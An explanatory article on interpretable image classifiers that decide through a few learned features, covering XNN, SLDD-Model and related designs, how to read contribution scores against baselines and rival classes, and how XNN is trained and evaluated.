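# Explanation networks that classify through a few learned features

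## What an explanation network is

An explanation network is a neural network that classifies an input by adding up the contributions of a few learned features. Because the sum has few terms, a person can see which features contributed to a decision and by how much. Researchers have built such networks mostly for image classification, where the standard classifiers are accurate but very hard to explain. Some explanation networks sit beside a trained classifier and imitate its output. Others replace the classifier's last layer and make the prediction themselves.

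### From a photograph to a class score

An ordinary classifier such as ResNet50, a widely used fifty-layer network, receives a photograph of a goldfinch as a grid of pixels. Successive layers of small filters turn the pixels into 2,048 feature maps. Each map is a coarse grid over the photograph, and a high value in a cell means that a particular learned pattern is present in that part of the photograph. Average pooling then replaces each map with the mean of its cells, which discards the pattern's position. The 2,048 means form the feature vector $f$. Each entry of $f$ is a "feature", and its value for a given image is the feature's activation.

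The last layer, or decision layer, is linear. For every class $c$ it multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{cj}\, f_j$$

The result $y_c$ is the logit, or raw score, of the class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts the weights in both the filters and the decision layer until the correct classes score high.

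Anyone with a copy of the network can print the 2,048 products behind the goldfinch logit, but the printout would not help them understand the classification. The features have index numbers instead of names, and to find out what one stands for, someone has to look through many images that activate it. There are also too many products to cite them all, and if an account cites only the ten largest, the 2,038 it leaves out may together outweigh them. Qi, Khorram and Li (2017), in *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations*, mention an earlier effort to visualise thousands of neurons and have people name each one, and doubt that this approach leads to a concise account. The usual alternative is a heat map, which marks the regions of the picture that mattered. Qi and colleagues object that each heat map belongs to a single image and yields no concept that carries over to others.

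Research on explanation networks often uses two photograph datasets, CUB-2011 and ImageNet-1K. CUB-2011 covers 200 bird species, with 5,994 training images, or about thirty per species, and 5,774 test images (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, *Take 5*, 2023). Telling such similar classes apart is called fine-grained classification. Annotators also marked the birds' parts and recorded attributes such as "red wing", so researchers can check after training whether a learned feature matches something a birdwatcher would recognise. Concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts first and then the class from the concepts, need such annotations for training, but most explanation networks do not. ImageNet-1K is much larger and more varied, with 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images.

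### A sum short enough to read

An explanation network keeps the linear form and shortens the sum:

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_{j \in S_c} w_{cj}\, f_j$$

Here $S_c$ is a small set of features, perhaps five, and each product $w_{cj} f_j$ is one feature's contribution to the score of class $c$. Qi and colleagues model this on everyday speech, writing that people like explanations of the form "A is something because of B, C, and D", such as "this is a bird because it has feathers, wings and a beak". In one of their examples, the prediction "European goldfinch" rests on two features. One contributes 63.1 to the score and responds to the golden feathers, and the other contributes 15.2 and responds to the red forehead. The network produced only the numbers and heat maps, and people who looked at the maps named the features "golden feather" and "red forehead".

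Qi and colleagues value the everyday form because it is short and because B, C and D are concepts that the listener already has. A sum with few terms is also short, but a feature can have a large weight in it without corresponding to any concept that people hold. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly note that in additive networks in general, the terms of the sum may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions between features unless further constraints are added. Much of the research on explanation networks is an attempt to supply such constraints.

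The survey also gives a more general form of the sum, in which the coefficients may change from one input to the next. If they stay the same for all inputs, the formula is an ordinary linear model on top of learned features. Its table of weights is then a global explanation, because it shows how the network treats a class in general. Multiplying the same weights by the activations of one image gives a local explanation of that one decision.

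### Imitating a classifier or replacing it

Qi and colleagues leave the original classifier unchanged and attach a small module to one of its later layers. The module compresses that layer's output into a few "x-features" and computes a weighted sum of them that should match the classifier's logit for one class. It includes an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to reconstruct it. They later named the design the Explanation Neural Network (XNN). Vaughan and others use the similar name xNN for a different design, an additive network for tabular data.

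An imitator like this does not reduce accuracy, since the old classifier still makes every decision. It can be faithful, meaning that its output stays close to that of the network it explains. But Qi and colleagues note that a module with a single feature equal to the logit would be perfectly faithful and not interpretable at all. Even for a good module, a close match shows only that a few features are enough to reconstruct the classifier's score, and the classifier may have computed that score differently.

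Norrenbrock and colleagues replace the last layer instead. Their SLDD-Model (for "sparse low-dimensional decision") starts from a trained classifier, keeps 50 of its features, and gives each class non-zero weights for about five of them. They then fine-tune the network, training the earlier layers further so that they adapt to the new decision layer, which stays frozen. On ImageNet-1K, they report, fine-tuning raised the test accuracy of a ResNet50 cut down to 50 features from 44.8% to 72.8%, compared with 76.1% for the dense baseline, the original classifier with all 2,048 features.

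In this kind of network, the explanation always matches the decision because the short sum produces the decision, though using a short sum can reduce accuracy. The guarantee covers only the last step, where the contributions are exact, because each activation is still computed by dozens of layers that nobody can read. Fine-tuning also changes the features, so the result is a new classifier from which we can learn little about the old one. A hospital that must account for a diagnosis its present classifier made last month therefore needs an imitator, but if it is choosing a classifier for next year, it can pick one that predicts through a few features from the start.

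Ji and colleagues make the same distinction between "post-hoc" methods, which explain a finished model through a separate explainer, and self-interpretable networks, which produce prediction and explanation together. They argue that post-hoc methods struggle to capture how the model processes its inputs. This is a reasonable concern about XNN, although its error against the classifier's output can at least be measured.

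### Few features, in three senses

Papers in this field all promise "few" features, and they do not all mean the same thing.

The whole decision layer may draw on a small pool of features, such as 50. A small pool takes less work to interpret, since one person can study every feature in it. Or each class may use only a few features, which keeps the explanation of each decision short. *DINO-QPM* (2026), a recent design for classification with large pretrained image models, calls a decision layer "sparse" if it has few non-zero weights and "low-dimensional" if its feature pool is small.

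A network can use few features for each class and still use many overall. Norrenbrock and colleagues also trained models with five features per class and an unrestricted pool of 2,048. Each decision had a short explanation, but the models still used 719 different features across all the classes, many of them specific to one class. Someone who wanted to understand the whole model would have had to study them all. With a pool of 50, classes have to share features. Two hundred bird species with five features each require 1,000 assignments, so a feature is used for 20 species on average and cannot simply be a detector for one of them. The classes can still be told apart, because 50 features allow more than two million different sets of five.

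In the remaining sense, "few" refers to the number of features active for a single image. A sparse autoencoder represents an activation vector with a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary may have more entries than the original vector has dimensions, and two pictures of the same species may activate different entries. XNN's autoencoder is also called sparse, but Qi and colleagues explain that this is because it rebuilds only some of the dimensions of the layer it compresses. Nothing forces the x-features themselves to be inactive.

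To get a decision layer with mostly zero weights, designers usually add a sparsity penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda \sum_{c,j} |w_{cj}|$$

Each unit of weight adds the same penalty $\lambda$, however small the weight already is. A weight that reduces the classification loss by less than its penalty therefore ends up at exactly zero. When $\lambda$ is high, almost all weights are zero, and more become nonzero as it falls. Norrenbrock and colleagues use the elastic net, a variant that also penalises the square of each weight. They compute a series of solutions with falling $\lambda$ and pick the one with the number of nonzero weights they want.

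That number is an average over classes, so one class may have two features and another nine. *QPM* (2025), a later design in the same line of work, gives every class the same number of features. The stated reason is that an earlier model, Q-SENN, spreads its features very unevenly over the classes, which makes some of them hard to interpret.

### Why about five

Designers have kept to about five features per class for years. *Q-SENN* (2023) compares itself with the SLDD-Model, which uses an average of five features out of 50, and the newest design, *MonoQPM* (2026), builds on a model with at most five for each class. Norrenbrock and colleagues base this choice on psychology. They write that people can consider only seven plus or minus two aspects at once, so a decision that uses that many should be possible to follow, and they aim for five so that everyone can follow it. They cite Miller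 (1956), *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*.

Miller did not study explanations. The first half of his paper is about absolute judgment, in which a person identifies stimuli presented one at a time. In one experiment, listeners learned to label tones by pitch. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more. However many tones there were, listeners could reliably sort them into only about six classes. The figure was about five for loudness, about four for the saltiness of water, and between ten and fifteen for the position of a pointer on a line. Each figure is the number of values a person can tell apart on one scale, not the number of aspects a person can weigh together, and Miller explicitly restricted the number seven to one-dimensional judgments. When tones varied in six respects at once, listeners could distinguish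 about 150 of them.

The other well-known limit in the paper is the span of immediate memory, the length of a list that someone can repeat after hearing it once. It was about nine items for binary digits and about five for one-syllable English words. Miller called it a fundamental mistake to treat the two limits as one process, because judgment is limited by the amount of information and memory by the number of familiar units, or "chunks". His closest statement to the designers' claim was a passing remark that people may be able to perceive only about ten dimensions at once, and he immediately added that no objective evidence supported it. At the end, he suspected that the repeated appearance of the number seven was "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

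Later research has not confirmed the number either. Cowan (2015), in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*, puts the limit at about three items for adults who must attend to all of them at once, and most of the memory models he reviews assume about four. He also prints an email from 2000 in which Miller recalls returning to the subject only occasionally, when someone who apparently had not read the paper over-generalised from it. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, still treat the choice between four units and seven as open. If the limit is four, a five-feature explanation is too long by the designers' reasoning. But it is doubtful that this reasoning applies, since people reading an explanation can look back at the list.

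Miller's work supports only the loose idea that shorter explanations are easier to understand. Some more direct evidence comes from Wong and colleagues, whose fitting method the SLDD-Model uses. According to Norrenbrock and colleagues, Wong's team found that people's understanding matched the decisions of a sparse layer better than those of a dense one. This result does not show that five is the right number of features. To justify a particular number, someone would have to give people explanations of four, five, eight and twelve features and test what they understood.

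Accuracy is the better argument for using five features per class. When Norrenbrock and colleagues varied the number, accuracy hardly changed unless they used fewer than five, whether the pool held 50 features or 2,048. *MonoQPM* likewise reports that allowing more features per class brought no significant gain on the real-world datasets used to evaluate QPM. On these benchmarks, then, a sixth feature makes the explanation longer with almost no gain in accuracy. It is less clear whether this holds for other problems. Norrenbrock and colleagues warn that the best pool size and number of features per class are hard to predict, and that finding them may take some experiments.

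## How contribution scores are computed and read

The decision layer only multiplies and adds, so the contributions $w_{cj} f_j$ and the bias sum exactly to the logit. With five features per class, a reader can check the sum by hand.

The goldfinch's golden feathers contribute 63.10 and its red forehead 15.19, for a total of 78.29. In a second example, a green-tailed towhee, green feathers contribute 37.23 and a red crown 28.53. Qi and colleagues conclude that the first feature is much more important than the second for the goldfinch and only slightly more important for the towhee. This is a fair reading, since the golden feathers supply about four fifths of the goldfinch's total and the green feathers a little over half of the towhee's. But neither example explains why the classifier preferred that species to a similar one, because XNN imitates one logit at a time to keep other classes from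 interfering.

### Comparing two classes

Suppose a network must tell apart two classes of yellow bird, A and B, and its decision layer has three features and no biases. In one photograph, the yellow-plumage feature has an activation of 3, the black-cap feature 1, and the streaked-breast feature 0.4.

| Feature | Activation | Weight for A | Contribution to A | Weight for B | Contribution to B | Difference, A minus B |
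|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow plumage | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Black cap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Streaked breast | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Logit | | | 7 | | 6.6 | +0.4 |

Class A wins by 7 to 6.6. The yellow plumage adds 6 to both scores, so it doesn't affect which class wins. A wins because the cap adds 1 to its score, while the streaks add only 0.6 to B's. Someone who saw only the sum for A would probably credit the plumage, since it supplies 6 of the 7 points.

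To explain a choice between two classes, then, a reader has to look at the differences:

$$y_A - y_B = (b_A - b_B) + \sum_j (w_{Aj} - w_{Bj})\, f_j$$

*Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) makes a related point about any classifier with a linear last layer. Only two directions in the classifier's representation matter for a choice between two classes, however many dimensions the representation has.

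The same thing happens with real photographs. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) studied a ResNet50 that often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. They approximated the network's last feature vector as a mixture of ten "concepts" extracted from its activations on beagles. They then divided the difference between the two logits among the concepts using integrated gradients, which adds up the slope of the output along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. Because only a linear layer follows the concepts, the slope is constant, and each concept's share is its activation times its weight difference, as in the last column of the table.

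One concept that ranked high for beagles mattered much less for distinguishing them from foxhounds, and another beagle concept favoured the foxhound. Several of the important concepts raised both logits, presumably because they captured what hounds or dogs have in common, so their effects partly cancelled. When Visser and colleagues compared the beagle with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with it less often, more of the concepts clearly favoured the beagle.

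They also tested the rankings by deleting concepts. Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two top-ranked concepts shifted the logit difference in the predicted direction more than removing random ones did. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured the rival class. They advise caution about the size of the scores, because the ten concepts only approximate the feature vector. An explanation network avoids this problem because its features are the actual inputs to the decision layer.

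A single-class explanation can even describe the wrong class. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes six visual prototypes meant to explain the class "Alaskan Malamute". The model assigned them an average probability of 0.14 for that breed and 0.37 for "Eskimo Dog". Prototypes chosen to contrast the malamute with the Siberian husky raised the average malamute probability to 0.50.

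Subtracting feature by feature works only if both classes use the same features. It works for the SLDD-Model, whose classes all share one pool of features, but not for XNN, because Qi and colleagues trained a separate module for each of the 200 bird species. They suggest that separate explanations could in principle be combined into one for many classes, but the goldfinch's "golden feather" and a similar feature in another species' module would still be different features with different scales. A reader could compare the two species' totals but could not cancel out what the species have in common.

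### More than two classes

Evidence that two classes share may still rule out a third. Suppose a third class, C, is a brown bird with weights of 0 for yellow plumage, 1 for a black cap and 1.5 for a streaked breast. Its logit is 1.6, which is 5.4 points below A's, because it gets nothing from the plumage. Yellow plumage therefore explains why the network chose A over C, but not why it chose A over B.

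With 200 species, every decision involves 199 such comparisons. *DiffGradCAM* (2025), a method for making heat maps, replaces them with one. It takes the logit of the class and subtracts either the mean of its rivals' logits or their log-sum-exp, which is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The mean represents a typical rival, while the log-sum-exp gives the most weight to the strongest. The mean is better for producing a sum that people can read, because subtracting it keeps the formula linear and each feature keeps its own contribution. Subtracting the log-sum-exp gives the log odds of the class against all the others combined, which is closer to the actual decision but no longer splits exactly into one term per feature.

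A comparison with the rivals also appears if one explains the probability instead of the logit, as *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) points out. If feature $j$ increases slightly, the probability $p_c$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial f_j} = p_c\Big(w_{cj} - \sum_k p_k\, w_{kj}\Big)$$

The term in brackets is the feature's weight for the class minus an average of its weights for all classes, with likelier classes counting more. A feature with a positive weight for class A can therefore lower the probability of A if its weights for the likely rivals are higher.

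Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, show that single-class scores can mislead badly. They plotted the curves of six toy models, each with three classes and one input. All three logits rose with the input in one model, fell in another, and oscillated in a third. All six models made identical predictions, because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. Similarly, in the bird example, subtracting 2 from both weights for yellow plumage lowers the logits of A and B to 1 and 0.6 and reduces the contribution from 6 to 0, but does not change the probabilities for these two classes.

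Zhang and colleagues solve this by shifting the curves after training so that they follow the probabilities, and they state that the technique also works for linear models. In an explanation network, the sparsity penalty already removes much of the ambiguity. A shift that gives many classes a non-zero weight for a feature raises the penalty without improving the predictions, so training tends to leave most classes with a weight of zero. If 20 of 200 species have a positive weight for yellow plumage, that weight separates them from the other 180 but does not help choose among the 20.

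### Measuring from a baseline

Multiplying a weight by an activation amounts to comparing the image with one in which the feature is zero. Visser and colleagues state this baseline and describe it as the absence of all concepts. The baseline could equally be the average activation over many images, which makes the contribution $w_{cj}(f_j - \bar f_j)$. The contributions must then be added to the logit of an image with average activations to give the image's logit.

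Suppose the averages are 2.5 for yellow plumage, 0.2 for a black cap and 0.8 for a streaked breast.

| | A, from zero | A, from the averages | B, from zero | B, from the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 0 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| Yellow plumage | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Black cap | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Streaked breast | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Logit | 7 | 7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The photograph, the weights and the logits are the same as before, but the streaked breast's contribution to B has changed from +0.6 to −0.6. Both numbers are correct, because the bird has more streaks than a bird with none, which supports B, but fewer than the average bird, which counts against B. The plumage's contribution has fallen from 6 to 1 because an average photograph would also get 5 of those 6 points.

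Contributions still depend on the baseline when the classes are compared by differences. The streaks contribute 0.6 more to B than to A when measured from zero, but 0.6 more to A than to B when measured from the averages, where A starts one point behind. An explanation that presents the streaks as evidence for or against a class therefore has to state the baseline so that the reader can interpret the sign.

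The choice of baseline depends on the purpose. Zero suits statements such as "the bird has a black cap", provided that an activation of zero means the pattern is absent. The average is more useful for showing what sets this photograph apart from others. Designers can also choose the average implicitly by standardising the features before the decision layer, which means subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its spread. An activation of zero is then the average, so the product of weight and activation already measures the contribution relative to the average.

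### Weights, duplicates and probabilities

Global explanations usually show a table of weights, which are harder to compare than contributions. The streaked breast has a weight of 1.5 for B and the black cap has a weight of 1 for A, yet the cap contributes more in this photograph. Multiplying the streak feature's activations by ten and dividing its weights by ten would leave every logit unchanged, but its weight for B would drop to 0.15. Weights of different features are comparable only if the features have a common scale, for instance after standardisation. Scale also affects which features remain after training, because a sparsity penalty acts on the size of the weights and a feature with small activations needs a large weight to have any effect.

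Contributions are harder to interpret when features overlap. Suppose the network had learned the black cap twice, as two features with identical activations, each with a weight of 0.5 for A. The logits would stay the same and A would still win by 0.4. But the largest difference between A and B would now be the 0.6 from the streaks, so a ranking of features would put the streaks first, even though they favor the losing class. Training could just as well have produced weights of 1 and 0, or of 3 and −2, and in the last case one copy of the cap would seem to count against A. Only the total for the two copies is meaningful, so a reader should add up the contributions of strongly correlated features before comparing them with others.

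Nor does a share of the logit correspond to a share of the probability. Softmax exponentiates the logits, which turns sums into products. In the two-class example, the odds of A against B are

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} = e^{\,y_A - y_B} = e^{0} \times e^{1} \times e^{-0.6} \approx 1 \times 2.72 \times 0.55 \approx 1.49$$

and the probability of A is 1.49 divided by 2.49, or about 0.60. The plumage supplies 86% of A's logit, but it multiplies the odds by 1 and so leaves them as they were. Bouneder, Léo and Lachapelle (2020), in *X-SHAP*, recommend reporting factors like these in fields such as insurance, where analysts are used to effects that multiply. For a model whose output is the exponential of a weighted sum, they derive a factor of $e^{w_j(f_j - \bar f_j)}$ for each feature, assuming that the features are independent. A factor above 1 raises the prediction relative to the baseline, and a factor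 below 1 lowers it.

The goldfinch's red forehead contributes 15.19 points to the class's logit, much less than the golden feathers do. If the other logits stay the same, those points still multiply the odds of the class by nearly four million. The two contributions don't show whether the classifier needed the red forehead to choose "goldfinch", because that depends on how close the next species came.

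### The link to Shapley values

Many explanation methods for other kinds of model report Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint result among the players who produced it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat features as the players and explain a prediction with a starting value plus one number per feature. They prove that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once: the starting value and the numbers add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same.

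To compute a Shapley value, one reveals the features one at a time and records how much the expected output changes when feature $j$ becomes known. The result depends on which features were known before, so one averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is the set already known, and $v(S)$ is the expected output given the values in $S$. For 50 features there are more than a quadrillion sets $S$, so in general the result can only be approximated.

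For a linear layer with independent features it takes one line. Independence means that the known features reveal nothing about the others, so each unknown feature enters at its average:

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i + \sum_{i \notin S} w_i \bar f_i$$

Revealing feature $j$ replaces $w_j \bar f_j$ with $w_j f_j$ and changes nothing else. The term in square brackets is therefore $w_j(f_j - \bar f_j)$ for every $S$, and since the fractions in front of it add up to one, this is also the Shapley value. The contributions measured from the averages in the table above are exactly the Shapley values of the decision layer. If unknown features are set to zero instead, the same steps give $w_j f_j$.

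Lundberg and Lee also state this result, but they give the starting value as the bias $b$, which is correct only if the weighted averages $w_j \bar f_j$ sum to zero. In the example, the bias is zero and the Shapley values for A are 1 and 0.8, so they add up to 5.2 less than the logit. The starting value must be the expected logit, $b + \sum_j w_j \bar f_j$, which agrees with their general definition.

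When features depend on one another, their Shapley values and contributions differ. If the duplicated black cap from the earlier example instead has weights of 1 and 0 for A, the first copy contributes 0.8, measured from the averages, and the second contributes nothing. But either copy reveals the value of the other, so whichever comes first in the order accounts for the whole change in the expected logit, and averaging over the orders gives each copy a Shapley value of 0.4. The Shapley values describe what a person could infer about the score from knowing a feature, while the contributions describe what the decision layer computed, which was unaffected by the second copy. An explanation network is meant to explain the computation, so the contributions are the better choice here, as long as the reader remembers that another training run might have used the other copy.

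### Which features are enough

Contributions divide a score among features. For classifiers with a linear last layer, *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) instead looks for a set of features whose present values guarantee the predicted class, whatever the values of the other features. Removing any one feature from the set breaks the guarantee. Logicians call such a set a prime implicant.

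The test for a guarantee is a worst case. For the predicted class $c$, a rival $k$ and a set $S$ of fixed features, the smallest possible lead is

$$\Gamma_k(S) = (b_c - b_k) + \sum_{j \in S} \Delta_j f_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \min_v\, \Delta_j v, \qquad \Delta_j = w_{cj} - w_{kj}$$

Each feature outside $S$ takes the permitted value $v$ that is least favorable to the predicted class. If the predicted class still leads every rival, $S$ is sufficient. To find a minimal set, Hoarau and colleagues start with all the features and remove them one at a time as long as every lead stays positive.

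Suppose that activations in the bird example range from 0 to 4, and that A and B are the only classes. If only the black cap is fixed, the streaks could rise to 4 and B would win by 5 points. If only the streaks are fixed, the cap could vanish and B would win by 0.6. If both are fixed, A leads by 0.4 whatever value the plumage takes. The minimal sufficient set therefore contains the cap and the streaks but not the plumage, which has the largest contribution. The streaks are included even though their contribution, measured from zero, favors B, because A wins only if they stay weak. If the brown bird, class C, is added as a possible class, the set must include the plumage too.

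This guarantee is stronger than any that a list of contributions can offer, but it requires upper limits on the activations, which the usual activation functions do not provide. Hoarau and colleagues therefore trained a network with a function that keeps activations between 0 and 1. They mention that one could instead estimate the limits from samples, but the guarantee would then be only statistical. The worst case also covers all combinations of permitted values, including many that no photograph would produce, so the sets are larger than they need to be for real images.

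In practice the sets were very large. For a network that used 512 features to distinguish only cats, dogs and birds, the best of three removal rules left 354 features on average. A rule that went through the features in their original order left 434. The order matters because a set is "minimal" if no feature can be removed from it, even though a smaller set may exist. Finding the smallest set is impractical when there are many features.

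An explanation of 354 features is useless to a reader, which suggests that the decision layer has to change, not the method of explanation. If each class uses five features, a comparison between two classes involves at most ten. The set of features that guarantees a class outscores all its rivals can still be larger, since it may have to include features that only the rivals use, as in the streaked breast example.

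### What the sum leaves out

All these calculations take the activations as given and ignore how the network computed them from the pixels. If someone painted the red forehead brown, the goldfinch score could fall by more or less than the forehead's 15.19 points. The two x-features come from the same earlier layers, so the paint might also change the activation for golden feathers.

Hoarau and colleagues trace the features in a sufficient set back to the pixels. Because the last layer is linear, the combined heat map is a weighted sum of the maps for the individual features. However, a heat map only marks places in the picture, and one place may have several properties. A yellow patch on a wing has a colour, a texture and an outline, and a contribution of 63.10 would not show which of them the feature had learned to detect.

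## Compressing a trained network into a few features

The "golden feather" and "red forehead" features behind the goldfinch's score belong to the XNN, not the original classifier. Qi and colleagues trained the XNN afterwards on the classifier's internal activations, and deliberately used no list of human concepts. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective from the same group at Oregon State University, gives two reasons for this choice. People and machines may reach the same answer in different ways, so human concepts could misdescribe how the machine does it. A network may also one day perform a task for which people have no concepts.

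### From 4,096 numbers to five

For the birds, Qi and colleagues explained a version of VGG19, a nineteen-layer image classifier, fine-tuned on CUB-2011. After its convolutional layers come fully connected ones, in which every value depends on all the values of the layer before. The XNN takes the output of the first fully connected layer, a vector $Z$ of 4,096 numbers, and passes it through a layer of 800 units and a layer of 100 units to a layer of only five. These five values are the x-features $E_1, \dots, E_5$, and a weighted sum of them estimates the classifier's logit $y$ for one species:

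$$\tilde y = \sum_{i=1}^{5} v_i\, E_i(Z)$$

Only this last step is linear. An ordinary neural network with about 3.4 million weights computes the x-features from $Z$, and it is no easier to understand than the VGG19 layers it bypasses.

The classifier stays frozen while the XNN learns to match its logits. Qi and colleagues used labels only to help choose the photographs. For each of the 200 species, they trained a separate XNN on 50 photographs of that species and 8,000 of others, giving the 50 extra weight to offset the imbalance. They kept the remaining eight to ten photographs of the species, and 2,000 of others, for testing.

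They settled on five x-features because adding more did not improve the results, and the extra ones ended up contributing nothing. Often, fewer than five account for most of the evidence for a decision. *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018), from the same group, counts how many x-features it takes to supply 90% of the positive contributions to a score. The averages for twelve bird species range from 1.2 for the northern fulmar to 2.9 for the green jay.

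### Why imitation is not enough

The obvious way to train the XNN is to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the classifier's logit, averaged over the $M$ training images:

$$L_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\tilde y^{(m)} - y^{(m)}\big)^2$$

This faithfulness loss depends only on the sum of the five terms, not on how much each contributes. Suppose the logit is 20. The first x-feature could equal 20 while the others stay at zero, all five could be identical and contribute 4 each, or one could contribute 50 and another −30. Each arrangement gives zero loss if the terms sum to the logit for every image. The first is the degenerate solution, in which a single feature copies the logit.

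Something close to this happened when they trained a plain network with three x-features on the faithfulness loss alone. Two of the heat maps were very similar, and only one of the three features contributed positively.

### Rebuilding part of the layer

To prevent this, Qi and colleagues add a decoder, another small network trained to reconstruct the 4,096 values of $Z$ from the five x-features. A copy of the logit is a poor basis for this reconstruction, since two photographs with the same goldfinch score can differ in thousands of other ways. The x-features therefore have to carry more varied information about the image.

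A full reconstruction would go too far in the other direction. $Z$ also contains information about branches, sky and everything else the classifier registers, and an ordinary autoencoder would spend its five features on whatever helps to rebuild the most of it, whether or not it matters for goldfinches. The XNN's autoencoder therefore rebuilds only some dimensions of $Z$. For each dimension $k$, let $Q_k$ be the average squared reconstruction error over the training images. The reconstruction loss is

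$$L_{\text{rec}} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{k=1}^{4096} \log\big(1 + q\,Q_k\big)$$

where $q$ is a positive constant. The logarithm makes it cheaper to reconstruct one dimension well and give up on another than to reconstruct both badly. Take two dimensions and set $q = 1$. If each has an error of 4, the penalty is $\log 5 + \log 5 \approx 3.22$. If one has an error of 0 and the other an error of 8, it is only $\log 9 \approx 2.20$, although the total error is the same. Without the logarithm the two cases would cost the same. Nobody chooses in advance which dimensions to give up. Training finds the ones that the x-features can rebuild while still predicting the logit.

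The third part of the loss, which Qi and colleagues took over from work on image generation, discourages x-features from duplicating one another. They call it the pull-away term. For each x-feature, it collects the activations on all training images into one long vector $\mathbf{E}_i$, and then averages the squared cosine over all pairs of different features:

$$L_{\text{pull}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(\frac{\mathbf{E}_i^{\top}\mathbf{E}_j}{\lVert\mathbf{E}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{E}_j\rVert}\right)^2$$

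If one x-feature has activations of 3, 4 and 0 on three images and another has 4, 3 and 0, their cosine is 0.96 and the pair adds 0.92 to the term. If the second has 0, 0 and 5 instead, the pair adds nothing. The term compares when the features are active but not where in the image they respond, so two features that respond to the same wing in different photographs count as completely distinct. Reducing the term to zero would also be undesirable. If activations cannot be negative, a cosine of zero means that two features are never active on the same image, so every decision would rest on a single feature.

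The complete loss is

$$L = L_{\text{faith}} + \beta\, L_{\text{rec}} + \eta\, L_{\text{pull}}$$

plus small penalties on the squared weights of the encoder, the decoder and the final sum. The constants $\beta$ and $\eta$ set how much the second and third terms count. Qi and colleagues call the whole arrangement a Sparse Reconstruction Autoencoder. None of its terms refers to anything a person would recognise, and an x-feature can satisfy all of them while responding to different markings on male and female woodpeckers.

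### How closely the XNN follows the classifier

Qi and colleagues compared the XNN with four alternatives. One was the plain network trained only to imitate. Another was an ordinary autoencoder that imitates the logit and also tries to reconstruct all of $Z$, and a third was an autoencoder that only reconstructs. The last was Lasso, a linear regression with a sparsity penalty, which selects a few of the 4,096 existing features and does not build new ones. These are the results for CUB-2011, averaged over the 200 species:

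| Method | Mean logit error (training images) | Same decision (test images) | Overlap of heat maps (0 is best) | Bird regions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNN | 0.08 | 99.99% | 0.66 | 7.2 |
| Plain network | 0.07 | 100.0% | 0.98 | 11.4 |
| Autoencoder, imitates and reconstructs | 0.10 | 99.98% | 0.88 | 9.0 |
| Autoencoder, only reconstructs | 4.15 | 69.28% | 0.63 | 8.4 |
| Lasso, about eight features | 3.58 | 71.53% | 1.21 | 8.2 |

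On test images, the XNN's average error was 0.17, which is small given that the logits mostly lie between 0 and 50. Adding the reconstruction and pull-away terms barely increased the error compared with pure imitation.

The 99.99% agreement is less impressive than it looks. To measure it, Qi and colleagues replaced the classifier's logit for one species with the XNN's estimate, left the other 199 logits alone, and checked whether the top-scoring species changed. On a photograph of a different species, the estimate can be off by many points without changing the result, as long as it stays below the highest logit. The test set had 2,000 such photographs and only eight to ten of the species in question. If every photograph counts equally, an XNN that was wrong on every photograph of its species could still agree with the classifier about 99.5% of the time. Lasso's result shows that a method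 can fail this test, but the test cannot distinguish one good approximation from another.

A harder test would use XNNs to produce all 200 logits at once. Errors would then matter most in close decisions, where an error of 0.17 on each of two species could reverse a lead of up to a third of a point. People are also most likely to want an explanation for these decisions.

Hamidi-Haines and colleagues came somewhat closer to such a test by looking only at photographs of the species whose logit they replaced. For eleven of their twelve species, accuracy did not change when the XNN's estimate replaced the original logit. For the green jay it rose from 94.7% to 96.5%, a difference of one photograph out of 57. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the 99.99%, because here an underestimate can make the network choose the wrong species. But the evaluation used up to 60 photographs per species,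 about as many as CUB-2011 contains, so the XNN had probably trained on most of them.

Qi and colleagues repeated the comparison on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, for ten kinds of room such as kitchens and hotel rooms. The classifier was VGG16, which is slightly shallower than VGG19. Agreement on test images fell to 94.79%, so replacing a single logit changed about one decision in twenty. The plain network reached 94.86%, and Lasso reached 88.55% using only five of the original features.

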